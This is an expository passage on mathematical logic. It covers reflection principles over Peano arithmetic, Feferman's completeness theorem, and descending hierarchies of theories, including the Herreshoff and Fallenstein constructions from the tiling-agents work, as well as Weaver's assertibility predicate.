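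Uniform reflection for PA is therefore equivalent to transfinite induction up to ε0. The theorems it adds to PA include some about ordinary numbers, such as Goodstein's theorem. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, and so on. To get the next term, we replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 4 = 2², the sequence runs 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for an immense number of steps. Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence eventually reaches 0.

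The proof of Goodstein's theorem replaces the base by ω at each step, so the numbers 4, 26 and 41 become ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 and ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. Ordinals cannot decrease for ever, so the sequence ends. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the theorem. But for each starting number m, the proof needs induction only up to some ordinal below ε0. PA can therefore prove "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0", and uniform reflection then gives the theorem.

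The strength of a reflection principle also depends on which proofs it covers. Freund studies "slow" proofs, defined using a function F that grows too fast for PA to prove that it always has a value. A proof that uses induction for formulas of complexity up to x + 1 counts only when accompanied by the value F(x). F does have a value for every x, so the same sentences have slow proofs and ordinary proofs. PA still cannot prove slow uniform reflection, but PA + Con(PA) already proves that adding it to PA is consistent. If F(x) allows induction up to complexity x + 2 instead, slow uniform reflection becomes as strong as the ordinary kind.

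### What reflection adds for one class of statements

Reflection for a consistent T is never conservative over T, but it may add little or nothing in a particular class of sentences. A Π1 sentence states that every number has some checkable property. Goldbach's conjecture, consistency statements and claims that a given program never halts can all take this form.

Let Con⁰(T) be 0 = 0, and let Conⁿ⁺¹(T) be the statement that T + Conⁿ(T) is consistent. By Goryachev's theorem, T with the local schema □_T φ → φ proves the same Π1 sentences as T with all the sentences Conⁿ(T).

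The local schema proves each Conⁿ(T) in turn, by the argument that earlier took it from Con(T) to the consistency of T + Con(T). For the other direction, let T extend PA, and suppose that T with k instances of the schema proves a Π1 sentence π. Then T + Conᵏ(T) proves π:

1. If it did not, there would be a model M_0 of T in which Conᵏ(T) is true and π is false.
2. PA can formalise the completeness theorem, so inside M_0 one can define a model M_1 of T + Conᵏ⁻¹(T). Inside M_1 one can define a model M_2 of T + Conᵏ⁻²(T), and so on up to M_k.
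3. If □_T φ is true in one of these models, φ is true in all later ones. Since ¬π is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, it implies its own provability, so π is false in all the models.
4. An instance □_T φ → φ fails in a model only if □_T φ is true there and φ is false. But then φ is true in all later models, so the instance cannot fail again.
5. Each of the k instances thus fails in at most one of the k + 1 models, and in some model they all hold. π must be true in that model, which contradicts step 3.

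Every Π1 theorem provable with k uses of local reflection is also provable with k rounds of consistency. Uniform reflection proves more, including the consistency of T together with the whole local reflection schema. Kolmakov derives this consistency statement from a restricted form of ω-consistency.

Beklemishev's conservation theorem, introduced above for Σ1 sentences, also covers larger classes. A Σn sentence begins with n alternating blocks of quantifiers, the first being "there exists". In a Πn sentence, the first is "for all". For Σn with n ≥ 1 and Πn with n ≥ 2, any sentence of the class that the full local schema proves also follows from the schema restricted to that class. Kogure and Kurahashi found a short proof. Suppose that T proves γ from a single axiom □φ → φ. That axiom is true if □φ is false, so T proves □φ ∨ γ. The axiom is also true if φ is true, so T proves φ → γ and hence,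 by D1 and D2, □φ → □γ. Together these give □γ ∨ γ, and the reflection axiom for γ then yields γ.

With several axioms, the argument applies reflection to disjunctions of γ with sentences of the form □φ_i. The class must therefore contain Σ1 sentences and be closed under disjunction, which rules out Π1. Π1 reflection is no stronger than Con(T), while the full schema also proves Con²(T). The proof uses D2 but not D3. Kogure and Kurahashi also construct Rosser predicates, for which D2 fails. With these predicates, the full reflection schema proves Con(T), but the schema restricted to a given class does not.

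These results matter to someone who relies on only one class of statements, such as an engineer who wants proofs that programs never enter a forbidden state, which is a Π1 claim. A consistent theory never proves a false Π1 sentence, because a calculation can confirm the counterexample. The engineer therefore needs the extended theory to be consistent, but it need not be sound. By Goryachev's theorem, she can replace the local schema with iterated consistency statements and still prove the same Π1 sentences. Proofs that programs halt on every input require Π2 sentences, and a consistent theory can prove false Π2 sentences.

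### Naming the levels beyond ω

Stating reflection for a theory requires a formula that describes its axioms, and different descriptions of the same axioms can give principles of different strength. *Reflection calculus and conservativity spectra* (Beklemishev, 2018) therefore attaches such a formula to every theory. The finite levels have an obvious choice of formula. Describing an infinite level requires a program that represents the level's ordinal, for example by computing which elements of a well-ordering come before which. Such a program is called an ordinal notation, and each ordinal that has one has many.

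Alan Turing introduced transfinite hierarchies of this kind in 1939. He proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 such that iterating local reflection along it, starting from PA, proves the sentence (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger 2024, *Feferman's completeness theorem*). The truth of the sentence is built into the notation, so the result does not provide a way around incompleteness.

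Goldbach's conjecture shows how the trick works. Let U be the theory whose axioms a program lists as follows. The program lists the axioms of T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, and checks the next even number before moving to each new level. If it ever finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it adds reflection for U itself.

- If the conjecture is true, the program never finds a counterexample, and U has exactly the axioms of T_ω.
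- If the conjecture is false, U contains reflection for itself and is inconsistent, like the theory T* above. PA can prove this conditional.

The next level adds reflection for U and so proves Con(U). By the second case, it also proves Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, this next level is a correct version of T_{ω+1}, and its proof of the conjecture is short. But to know that U is T_ω, one must already know that the program never finds a counterexample, so someone who trusts T_ω under its usual description has no reason to trust it under this one.

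No single notation gives a theory that proves every true Π1 sentence. The theory at each notation is consistent and has listable axioms, so by Gödel's theorem it leaves some true Π1 sentence unproved.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that iterated local reflection could prove every arithmetical truth, given a suitable notation. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962 but showed that the conjecture holds for uniform reflection. For every true arithmetical sentence φ, there is a computable well-ordering along which iterated uniform reflection, starting from PA, proves φ.

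Feferman's proof is notoriously difficult. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), it simulates the ω-rule, which infers ∀x φ(x) from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), …, in the version where a program generates the proofs of the premises. Pakhomov and his co-authors give a much shorter proof:

1. Refuting φ means choosing witnesses for the "there exists" quantifiers in ¬φ. Finite partial choices that have not yet failed form a tree, and an infinite branch is a successful refutation. Arrange the nodes in a line, each node after all its descendants. The resulting computable ordering L is a well-ordering if and only if φ is true.
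2. PA with transfinite induction along L proves φ.
3. Uniform reflection iterated along L, with one more step at the end, proves transfinite induction along L.

The third step uses Löb's theorem. Let θ be the claim that, for every b below a in L, the theory at position a proves induction up to b. Suppose PA proves θ. Then the theory at a proves that the theory at b proves induction up to every c below b. Reflection for the theory at b then gives induction up to every such c, and hence up to b. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □θ → θ and, by Löb's theorem, θ.

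Step 3 does not require L to be a well-ordering, so the construction gives an ordering along which iterated reflection proves φ even if φ is false. If φ is false, L contains an infinite descending sequence, and the induction that showed every level to be sound does not apply. One has reason to trust the proof only if one knows that L is a well-ordering, which is equivalent to φ.

Pakhomov and colleagues also determine how long the iteration must be. A true Π_{2n+1} sentence needs an ordering of length at most ω^n + 1, so every arithmetical truth appears below ω^ω. In Stephen Kleene's notation system, which Turing and Feferman used, ω^(n+1) + 1 suffices. For Π1 sentences, this is Turing's ω + 1. These low bounds show that the length of the iteration does not measure how hard a sentence is to prove, since the notation itself can supply what the proof needs.

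There is also a single path of Kleene notations along which iterated reflection proves all arithmetical truths. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that no such path can be defined even by a formula of the form "there is a set of numbers such that …" followed by an arithmetical condition. Feferman stressed that his theorem had limited significance for what people can know.

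With natural notations, such as the usual one for ordinals below ε0, the length of the iteration reflects the strength of the theory, but there is no agreed general definition of "natural". Another remedy is autonomy, which allows iteration along an ordering only after an earlier level has proved that the ordering is well-founded. Turing's description of T_ω would fail a strict version of this test, because its program is known to name ω only if the sentence in question is true. According to Halbach, someone who starts from PA can reach at least every level below ε0 by autonomous iteration.

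### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Feferman was interested in these hierarchies because he held that accepting a theory makes certain stronger theories acceptable too, and that reflection principles generate these stronger theories. On this view, now called the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts T is committed to the soundness of T, although T does not prove it. The commitment then extends to T_1, T_2 and beyond.

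Łełyk and Nicolai derive the commitment to uniform reflection from two principles that seem much weaker:

- **Invariance.** If a weak arithmetic proves that an efficient procedure turns every proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in T′, then T′ carries all the commitments of T.
- **Reflection.** If a weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then ∀x φ(x) is a commitment of T.

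For a formula φ(x), we can add to T the axioms Prf_T(p, φ(n)) → φ(n) for all numbers p and n. T already proves each of them, by the two-case argument about concrete proofs, and the proofs are easy to construct. By Invariance, the enlarged list of axioms carries no commitments that T lacks. By Reflection, it carries a commitment to uniform reflection for φ, the statement that for all p and n, if p codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n). Łełyk and Nicolai prove that repeating the process justifies every level below ω², and conjecture that it reaches at least ω^ω.

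Either principle alone can be harmless. Invariance holds if the commitments of T are just its theorems, and Reflection adds nothing new to theories like PA whose axioms come from ordinary schemas. A sceptic will question their combination. The added axioms φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … are there only because T proves each of them separately, whereas someone who takes them all as axioms plausibly does so because she believes ∀x φ(x). Passing from the added axioms to ∀x φ(x) has the same effect as the quantified rule, which already goes beyond T.

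Walter Dean replied in 2015 that a theory can be stable, meaning that a person may have good reasons for accepting it that do not extend to its soundness. PRA is the natural example, because a finitist who accepts it and adds uniform reflection has accepted all of PA, including induction for statements she may regard as meaningless. Likewise, someone may hold that PA contains just what follows from our grasp of the natural numbers, and that induction up to ε0 requires further concepts. The results of Kreisel and Lévy show exactly how much each of them would have to accept by adding uniform reflection.

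It is also a mistake to apply the thesis to some theories, such as PA + ¬Con(PA). Dean's formulation excludes this theory by requiring ω-consistency. Halbach objects that people can make their commitments explicit only if they can tell whether such a condition holds, and in general they cannot. He adds that soundness proofs are not a formality, since logicians have made serious mistakes even in stating systems of logic.

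Halbach's own challenge, the "overthinking objection", is that a reasonable theory may become inconsistent if one reflects on it often enough. His main example is the conservative theory of truth from the previous section, which eventually becomes inconsistent under repeated global reflection. A defender of the thesis could reply that the theory was unreasonable from the start, but would then have to explain what is wrong with it.

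If PA is sound, the objection does not threaten it, because uniform reflection then leads only to true arithmetical sentences, however often one iterates it along a genuine well-ordering. Someone who accepts PA because she believes that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and that logic preserves truth therefore has a good reason to accept reflection too. A person could use every axiom and rule of PA without holding these beliefs, and would then lack this reason.

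## Descending hierarchies and the theory with an unspecified index

In the rising hierarchy, each theory proves reflection only for theories below it, so a chain of theories that each prove reflection for the next must end. T_3 proves reflection for T_2, T_2 for T_1 and T_1 for T_0, but T_0 proves it for none of them. A chain that starts at T_ω also ends, because T_ω proves reflection for every T_n, but each T_n is only finitely many steps above T_0. The same is true of all later levels, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

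In October 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether theories could vouch for one another forever without this loss. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, is about AI systems that build successors and need to rely on the successors' proofs, but the question is one of logic.

The theories cannot prove each other's consistency in a circle. Suppose that A proves Con(B) and B proves Con(A). If A were inconsistent, B would prove that A is inconsistent, because this is a Σ1 fact, and B would then be inconsistent too. This reasoning can be formalized in A, so A proves Con(A) from Con(B), which is impossible if A is consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) points out that longer circles fail in the same way. The remaining option is an endless sequence in which each theory proves the consistency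 of the next.

### A hierarchy with no bottom

The direct approach is to let S_n be T together with the axiom

□_{n+1} φ → φ

for every sentence φ, where □_n now stands for provability in S_n. So S_0 vouches for S_1, S_1 for S_2, and so on. The definition of each theory refers to the next one and never reaches a starting point, but it is legitimate. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a result of Will Sawin's that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

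Every S_n is inconsistent, because each level has the same form as the next. Raising every index in an S_0 proof by one turns each axiom about S_1 into the matching axiom about S_2, so the result ought to be a proof in S_1. If φ mentions no levels, the shift leaves it unchanged, so S_1 proves φ whenever S_0 does. If S_0 can prove this, it proves □_0 φ → □_1 φ. It also has the axiom □_1 φ → φ, so it proves □_0 φ → φ. With ⊥ for φ, this is Con(S_0), so S_0 is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

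The shift needs more care than this, because the index of a level is an ordinary number. A proof might use some fact about the number 0 that is false of 1. We can avoid the problem by working with one sentence that the shift does not affect. Let C be "some S_k is consistent", and reason in T + C:

1. Some S_k is consistent.
2. S_k contains T. By its axiom □_{k+1} ⊥ → ⊥, it also proves that S_{k+1} is consistent, and therefore it proves C.
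3. So S_k proves everything that T + C proves. Since S_k is consistent, T + C is consistent too.

T + C thus proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and T proves ¬C. In particular, T proves that S_1 is inconsistent. S_0 contains T but proves that S_1 is consistent, so S_0 is inconsistent. The same argument applies to every other level.

### The uniformity condition

Step 2 relies on T's being able to prove, for all k at once, that S_k vouches for S_{k+1}. Some sequences lack this property. Haim Gaifman once asked whether a program could generate a sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay answered him independently. Łełyk and Walsh state the answer in two halves, for theories U_0, U_1, U_2 and so on that extend PA and have computably listable axioms:

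- There is a computable sequence of sound theories such that, for each n, U_n proves Con(U_{n+1}).
- There is no computably listable sequence of consistent theories for which PA proves the single sentence "for every n, U_n proves Con(U_{n+1})".

The two halves are compatible. In the first half, "U_n proves Con(U_{n+1})" is a true Σ1 sentence for each n, so PA proves each instance, but PA does not prove the single statement that U_n proves Con(U_{n+1}) for every n.

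Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, give a short proof of the second half that follows the same pattern as the argument with C. They assume consistency only for the first theory, and they replace PA with elementary arithmetic (EA), the weak theory with exponentiation. Any sequence defined simply by having each theory vouch for the next meets the uniformity condition and collapses. A sequence can avoid collapse only if PA cannot prove that it goes on for ever.

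### When no descending sequence exists

Limiting what PA or EA can prove about the sequence allows a descending hierarchy only for weak forms of trust. A theory is Π3-sound if all its Π3 theorems are true, or equivalently if it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no program can list extensions U_0, U_1, U_2, … of EA such that U_0 is Π3-sound and each U_n proves that U_{n+1} is Π3-sound. This holds regardless of what PA or EA can prove about the sequence.

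Let DS be the sentence "some program lists a sequence of this kind", and reason in EA + DS:

1. Take such a sequence and drop U_0 from it. In the shortened sequence, every theory still proves that the next is Π3-sound.
2. The last statement has the form "for every n there is a proof …", so it is a true Π2 sentence. Since U_0 is Π3-sound, it is consistent with this sentence.
3. U_0 also proves that U_1, which now comes first, is Π3-sound. So U_0 together with the Π2 sentence proves DS, with the shortened sequence as the example.
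4. EA + DS is therefore consistent.

EA + DS proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and DS is false. In the Friedman–Smoryński–Solovay theorem, the base theory had to prove that the descent continues. Here the descent need only continue in fact, because a Π3-sound theory is consistent with that fact even if it cannot prove it, whereas a theory that is merely consistent might refute the fact.

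For Σ1-soundness, which is weaker, descending sequences do exist. Pakhomov and Walsh construct one from sentences φ_0, φ_1, φ_2 and so on. Let IΣ2 be the fragment of PA with induction only for Σ2 formulas. The sentence φ_n amounts to

"some p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence, and iterating Σ1 reflection p − n times over EA gives a Σ1-sound theory".

All these sentences are false, since IΣ2 proves no false Σ1 sentence. For each ordinary number k, EA proves that k does not code such a proof, so EA proves that any such p is greater than k. EA + φ_n therefore proves that p − n is at least 1. The last of the p − n rounds of reflection asserts the soundness of the theory with p − (n + 1) rounds, and from this EA + φ_n proves that EA + φ_{n+1} is Σ1-sound. The number of rounds goes down by one at each level but never reaches zero, because EA proves that p > n for each ordinary n. Although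 φ_n is false, EA + φ_n proves no false Σ1 sentence.

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether Π3-sound theories could form a descending sequence if no program had to list it. Łełyk and Walsh find that the answer depends on how one describes the sequence. If a formula states which sentences are axioms of U_n, then a Π1 formula can describe such a sequence but a Σ1 formula cannot. If the formula instead picks out, for each n, a program that lists the axioms of U_n, then no Σ2 formula can describe such a sequence, provided that each theory proves that there is a next one. So under these conditions, even a computer that could decide which programs halt could not generate the sequence.

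Pakhomov and Walsh rule out all descending sequences for a still stronger form of soundness. ACA_0 is a theory about numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. A Π¹₁ sentence begins "for every set of numbers" and continues with an arithmetical condition, and a theory is Π¹₁-sound if all its Π¹₁ theorems are true. No infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA_0, computable or not, has each theory proving the Π¹₁-soundness of the next. The proof follows the four steps above. It covers all sequences because a sequence of theories can be coded as a set of numbers, so these theories can quantify over every sequence, including those that no formula defines.

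Every such theory therefore has a reflection rank, the least ordinal greater than the ranks of all the theories in this class that it proves sound. ACA_0 has rank 0, and α rounds of Π¹₁ reflection give a theory of rank α. For theories somewhat stronger than ACA_0, the rank equals an older measure of strength, the least upper bound of the lengths of the computable orderings that the theory proves to be well-orderings. This may explain why the theories mathematicians use seem to be linearly ordered by strength, with no infinite descending sequences. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* draws the general lesson that a descending sequence either is hard to define or contains unsound theories.

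### Herreshoff's guarded hierarchy

Herreshoff found a sequence in which each theory proves full reflection for the next and all the theories are consistent. By Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem they can't all be sound. His idea was to put a condition in front of every reflection axiom. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the standard theory of sets, and take T to be PA. M_n is PA together with the axiom

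ψ(n) → (□_{n+1} φ → φ)

for every sentence φ, where □_n now stands for provability in M_n.

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for each n, and PA can prove each instance by a finite check. So M_n, like S_n, proves □_{n+1} φ → φ for every φ. But PA does not prove "for every n, ψ(n)", which is Con(ZF). If it did, ZF would prove its own consistency, because ZF proves everything that PA proves. PA therefore cannot use the conditions to show that every M_n proves these implications, and the argument against the sequence of S_n does not apply.

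To prove that M_0 is consistent, we look at what would happen if ZF were not. Reason in ZF:

1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then ψ(n) is false for some n. Take the first such n.
2. Each reflection axiom of M_n begins with the false condition ψ(n), so it is true. The axioms of PA are true as well, so M_n is sound.
3. M_{n−1} adds to PA only axioms which state, under a condition, that theorems of M_n are true. They are, so M_{n−1} is also sound. Repeating this step shows that M_{n−2}, M_{n−3} and so on are sound, down to M_0.

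ZF thus proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then M_0 is consistent. If M_0 were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, M_0 is too. M_0 proves Con(M_1), and a consistent theory proves only true Π1 sentences, so M_1 is also consistent. The same reasoning shows that M_2 is consistent, and so on for each later theory.

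Albert Visser had described nearly the same construction in 1988. According to Łełyk and Walsh, each theory in his version has reflection for the next as long as no number up to its own index codes a contradiction in ZF.

The price is that every M_n proves a falsehood, namely that ZF is inconsistent. Let χ be the sentence ∃n ¬ψ(n), and let G be "some M_k does not prove χ". Reason in PA + G:

1. Take a k for which M_k does not prove χ. Then M_k + ¬χ is consistent.
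2. ¬χ implies ψ(k), so M_k + ¬χ proves □_{k+1} χ → χ. Since it also proves ¬χ, it proves that M_{k+1} does not prove χ. It therefore proves G.
3. M_k + ¬χ also contains PA, so PA + G is consistent.

PA + G proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and PA proves that every M_k proves χ. In particular, PA proves □_1 χ. From this and the axiom ψ(0) → (□_1 χ → χ), M_0 derives ψ(0) → χ. If ψ(0) is false, χ holds anyway, so M_0 proves χ. The same argument works at every level.

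Like PA + ¬Con(PA), each M_n is therefore ω-inconsistent and not even Σ1-sound. M_0 proves that the hierarchy has a bottom, at the first n where the condition fails, but it cannot prove which n that is. This unsoundness is a serious defect in a theory that someone means to rely on. For instance, M_0 proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will eventually halt, so a plan that waits for it to halt would look safe to anyone who trusted M_0.

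Replacing ZF with something else does not remove the defect, because the derivation of χ uses no property of ψ. A different condition only changes which falsehood the theories prove. Full reflection includes Π3-soundness, so Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem shows that if a program can list a sequence of this kind, the sequence's first theory is not Π3-sound.

The falsehood disappears if each theory asserts only that the next is consistent. Let N_n be PA with the single extra axiom ψ(n) → Con(N_{n+1}). The proof that M_0 is consistent also works for N_0, and all later levels are then consistent, as before. The extra axioms are now true, because they assert only that these theories are consistent. So if PA is sound and ZF is consistent, every N_n is sound. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* presents a sequence with this property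 from joint work with Paul Christiano, done soon after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already shown that such sequences exist.

N_n proves Con(N_{n+1}), so someone reasoning in N_n can accept the Π1 theorems of N_{n+1}, which were all that the engineer in the previous section needed. They cannot in general accept theorems of N_{n+1} which state that a program halts.

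### One theory with an unspecified index

Benja Fallenstein's other proposal, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff include in their paper, does away with the sequence. There is one theory, T_κ, with a new constant κ that stands for some natural number. It consists of T and, for every formula φ(κ) of the extended language, the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ−1)).

Here □ stands for provability in T_κ itself, a self-reference that the diagonal lemma again allows, and φ(κ−1) is φ with κ−1 substituted for κ. As in uniform reflection, φ may also contain variables for numbers. κ names a number when it appears outside the box, but inside the box it is only a symbol in the sentence whose provability is in question.

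Suppose that κ is 7 and that T_κ proves "κ has property A". The axiom then lets us conclude that 6 has property A, but not that 7 does. If φ does not contain κ, the axiom simplifies to κ > 0 → (□φ → φ).

T_κ comes close to doing what T* was meant to do, because its reflection axioms cover its own proofs. Yet if T is sound, every theorem of T_κ is true no matter which natural number κ names. The proof is by induction on that number.

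- **κ = 0.** The condition κ > 0 is false, so all the new axioms are true. The axioms of T are true as well, and logic preserves truth, so every theorem is true.
- **κ = n + 1.** Assume that every theorem is true when κ names n. If T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. When κ names n + 1, φ(κ−1) means φ(n), so the new axiom for φ is true. This holds for all the new axioms, so every theorem is true.

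The axioms are about provability in T_κ, and which sentences T_κ proves does not depend on what κ names. The induction therefore checks the truth of one fixed set of theorems for each value of κ in turn.

### Why the new constant adds no old theorems

T_κ is also a conservative extension of T. Both standard methods of proving this are easy here, and they work for every T, whether or not it is sound.

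For a proof using models, we take any model of T and interpret κ as its 0. Then κ > 0 is false and all the new axioms hold. If T_κ proves a sentence φ that doesn't contain κ, then φ holds in the original model. This is true of every model of T, so T proves φ.

With proofs, we take any proof in T_κ and write 0 for κ throughout. Axioms of T remain axioms of T, including any induction axioms in which κ occurred. Each new axiom becomes

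0 > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(0−1)),

where 0−1 counts as 0. T proves this at once because it refutes 0 > 0. The symbol κ survives inside the box only because what stands there is a code number, and the replacement does not affect numbers. The result is a proof in T, longer than the original by only a few lines for each new axiom. If T_κ proves φ(κ), then T proves φ(0), and if φ does not contain κ, T proves φ itself.

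T can verify this simple replacement of symbols, so for sentences φ without κ, T proves that φ is a theorem of T_κ exactly when φ is a theorem of T. The compositional theory of truth CT⁻ needed much harder arguments, because no single replacement makes its axioms trivial.

Conservativity does not make T_κ useful if T proves its own inconsistency, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does. This T therefore also proves □⊥, so T_κ derives κ = 0 from the axiom κ > 0 → (□⊥ → ⊥). T_κ proves no new falsehoods about numbers, but its reflection axioms never apply because they require κ > 0.

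### What each value of κ provides

The strength of T_κ lies in what it proves under assumptions about κ. If we assume κ = 1, the new axioms give ∀x(□_T φ(x) → φ(x)) for every formula φ(x) without κ, because T_κ contains T. These are the axioms of T_1, the first level of the rising hierarchy.

Now assume κ = 2, and suppose T_1 proves a sentence φ. As we just saw, T_κ then proves κ = 1 → φ, and T can verify this. The reflection axiom for the formula κ = 1 → φ yields κ−1 = 1 → φ. Since κ = 2, φ follows. So κ = 2 gives us reflection for T_1, and hence all of T_2. In the same way, κ = 3 gives T_3, which has three levels of reflection over T.

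Assuming κ = n yields exactly the theorems of T_n, apart from sentences that contain κ. For n = 1, replacing κ by 1 throughout a proof makes each new axiom equivalent to □φ(κ) → φ(0). If T_κ proves φ(κ), then T proves φ(0), as the replacement of κ by 0 showed, so this axiom follows from reflection for T, which T_1 has. For n = 2, the axiom becomes □φ(κ) → φ(1). By the case n = 1, T_1 proves φ(1) whenever T_κ proves φ(κ), so reflection for T_1 is enough. The same argument applies to each larger n in turn.

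A single theorem φ(κ) of T_κ thus means that T proves φ(0), T_1 proves φ(1), T_2 proves φ(2), and so on. In the rising hierarchy, a reasoner has to choose a level and can then vouch only for theories that differ from its own. Two reasoners who both use T_κ have the same axioms, and each can accept the other's proofs but must replace κ with κ−1.

### Where Löb's argument stops

If T_κ proved □φ → φ for every φ, Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent. It proves this only under the assumption κ > 0, so we should look for a contradiction with a sentence L that takes the assumption into account:

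L ↔ ¬□(κ > 0 → L).

L amounts to "L is not provable in T_κ, even if one assumes κ > 0". T_κ proves each of the following lines:

1. □(κ > 0 → L) → □(κ > 0 → ¬□(κ > 0 → L)), from the equivalence by D1 and D2.
2. □(κ > 0 → L) → □□(κ > 0 → L), by D3.
3. □(κ > 0 → L) → □(κ > 0 → ⊥), from lines 1 and 2.
4. κ > 0 → (□(κ > 0 → ⊥) → (κ−1 > 0 → ⊥)), a reflection axiom.
5. κ > 1 → ¬□(κ > 0 → L), from lines 3 and 4.
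6. κ > 1 → L, from line 5 and the equivalence.
7. □(κ > 1 → L), from line 6 by D1.

A contradiction would require □(κ > 0 → L), but line 7 has κ > 1 instead of κ > 0. The shift from κ to κ−1 in line 4 raised the assumption. Starting again with a sentence built from κ > 1 does not help, because the argument would then end with κ > 2.

These lines match what happened in the rising hierarchy. L is equivalent to the Gödel sentence of T_1, since T_1 contains everything about numbers that follows from κ > 0. If T_1 is consistent, it does not prove L. Line 6 means that T_2 proves L.

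### The costs

If T is consistent, T_κ does not prove κ > 0, because substituting 0 for κ in such a proof would give a proof of 0 > 0 in T. So T_κ cannot assert □φ → φ without a condition. Drawing conclusions about ordinary numbers from its reflection axioms requires an added assumption about κ. The assumption κ > 0 has exactly the strength of one round of reflection over T, and its justification has to come from outside T_κ.

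The box □ must also exclude proofs that assume κ > 0. If we added κ > 0 as an axiom and let □ cover proofs that use it, the new theory would prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ that does not contain κ. It would then prove its own consistency, and so be inconsistent.

Each time a reasoner accepts a conclusion without seeing its proof, the lower bound on κ in that conclusion rises by one. Suppose a reasoner learns that T_κ proves κ > 5 → φ, where φ does not contain κ, but has not seen the proof. The reflection axiom gives κ−1 > 5 → φ under the assumption κ > 0, which amounts to κ > 6 → φ. If a second reasoner then learns only that T_κ proves κ > 6 → φ, the same step gives κ > 7 → φ. There is no fixed limit on the number of such steps, but each particular value of κ imposes one.

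We could try to remove the limit by assuming κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on. If T is sound, the result is consistent, because any one proof uses finitely many of these assumptions and some number satisfies those. Its theorems without κ are those of T_ω. But no natural number satisfies all the assumptions, so the theorems that contain κ are no longer true for any ordinary value.

This makes T_κ similar to Herreshoff's hierarchy. M_n behaves like T_κ with κ equal to the distance from n to the first number at which ψ fails. That distance shrinks by one at each level and never reaches 0 at any level we can name. But M_n asserts that ψ fails at some number, which is false if ZF is consistent, whereas T_κ asserts nothing false because it leaves the value of κ open.

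A later post on the discussion site LessWrong proposed letting κ stand for an ordinal, so that infinitely many levels could lie below it. The reflection axiom then takes a proof of φ(κ) to φ(β) for any β below κ, and the plan was to prove soundness by transfinite induction. But the intended application also needed to replace κ with κ−1, and an ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor. The author found the error and marked the formalism as mistaken. Even without this error, ordinals could not have made the descent endless if κ fell at every step. The first step down from ω can reach any finite number n, but at most n steps can follow it.

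## Assertibility: a predicate that covers every theorem but does not imply truth

T_κ can have reflection axioms for all its own proofs because those axioms let it infer only the weaker φ(κ−1) from a proof of φ(κ). The system that Weaver published in December 2013 weakens the conclusion differently, inferring from the provability of φ only that φ is assertible, which does not imply φ. It can then prove a single sentence, without any index, stating that all its theorems are assertible.

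A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver also calls such a justification a proof, in the informal sense of an argument that compels a rational person to accept its conclusion. No formal system captures exactly these arguments. We can count all of a system's proofs as conclusive only if we know that the system is sound, and then we can also conclude that it is consistent, which the system itself does not prove. Weaver therefore leaves assertibility undefined and gives axioms for it.

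### The axioms

Let T be a theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA. The system T_A adds a predicate A that applies to codes of sentences, including sentences that contain A. Its logic is intuitionistic, which means that it lacks the general law of excluded middle, φ ∨ ¬φ. It keeps this law for arithmetical formulas as an extra axiom, so reasoning about numbers stays classical. ¬φ abbreviates φ → ⊥, where ⊥ is 0 = 1. T_A has the axioms of T, induction for all formulas of the new language, and the following:

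1. A⌜φ ∨ ψ⌝ ↔ A⌜φ⌝ ∨ A⌜ψ⌝
2. A⌜φ ∧ ψ⌝ ↔ A⌜φ⌝ ∧ A⌜ψ⌝
3. ∃n A⌜φ(n)⌝ → A⌜∃n φ(n)⌝
4. A⌜∀n φ(n)⌝ ↔ ∀n A⌜φ(n)⌝
5. A⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (A⌜φ⌝ → A⌜ψ⌝)
6. φ → A⌜φ⌝ (capture)

Each of the first five is a single statement about all codes, while capture is a schema with one axiom for each formula. Together with the logical axioms, these are the main axioms. The jump axiom completes the system:

∀g(Ax(g) → A(g)),

where Ax(g) means "g codes a main axiom".

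In *The semantic conception of proof*, Weaver (2011) derives the laws for A from what a proof of each kind of sentence must contain. For example, a proof of φ ∨ ψ is a proof of φ or a proof of ψ. Axiom 3 has no converse because a proof that some argument p establishes ∃n φ(n) yields an actual instance only if p is reliable.

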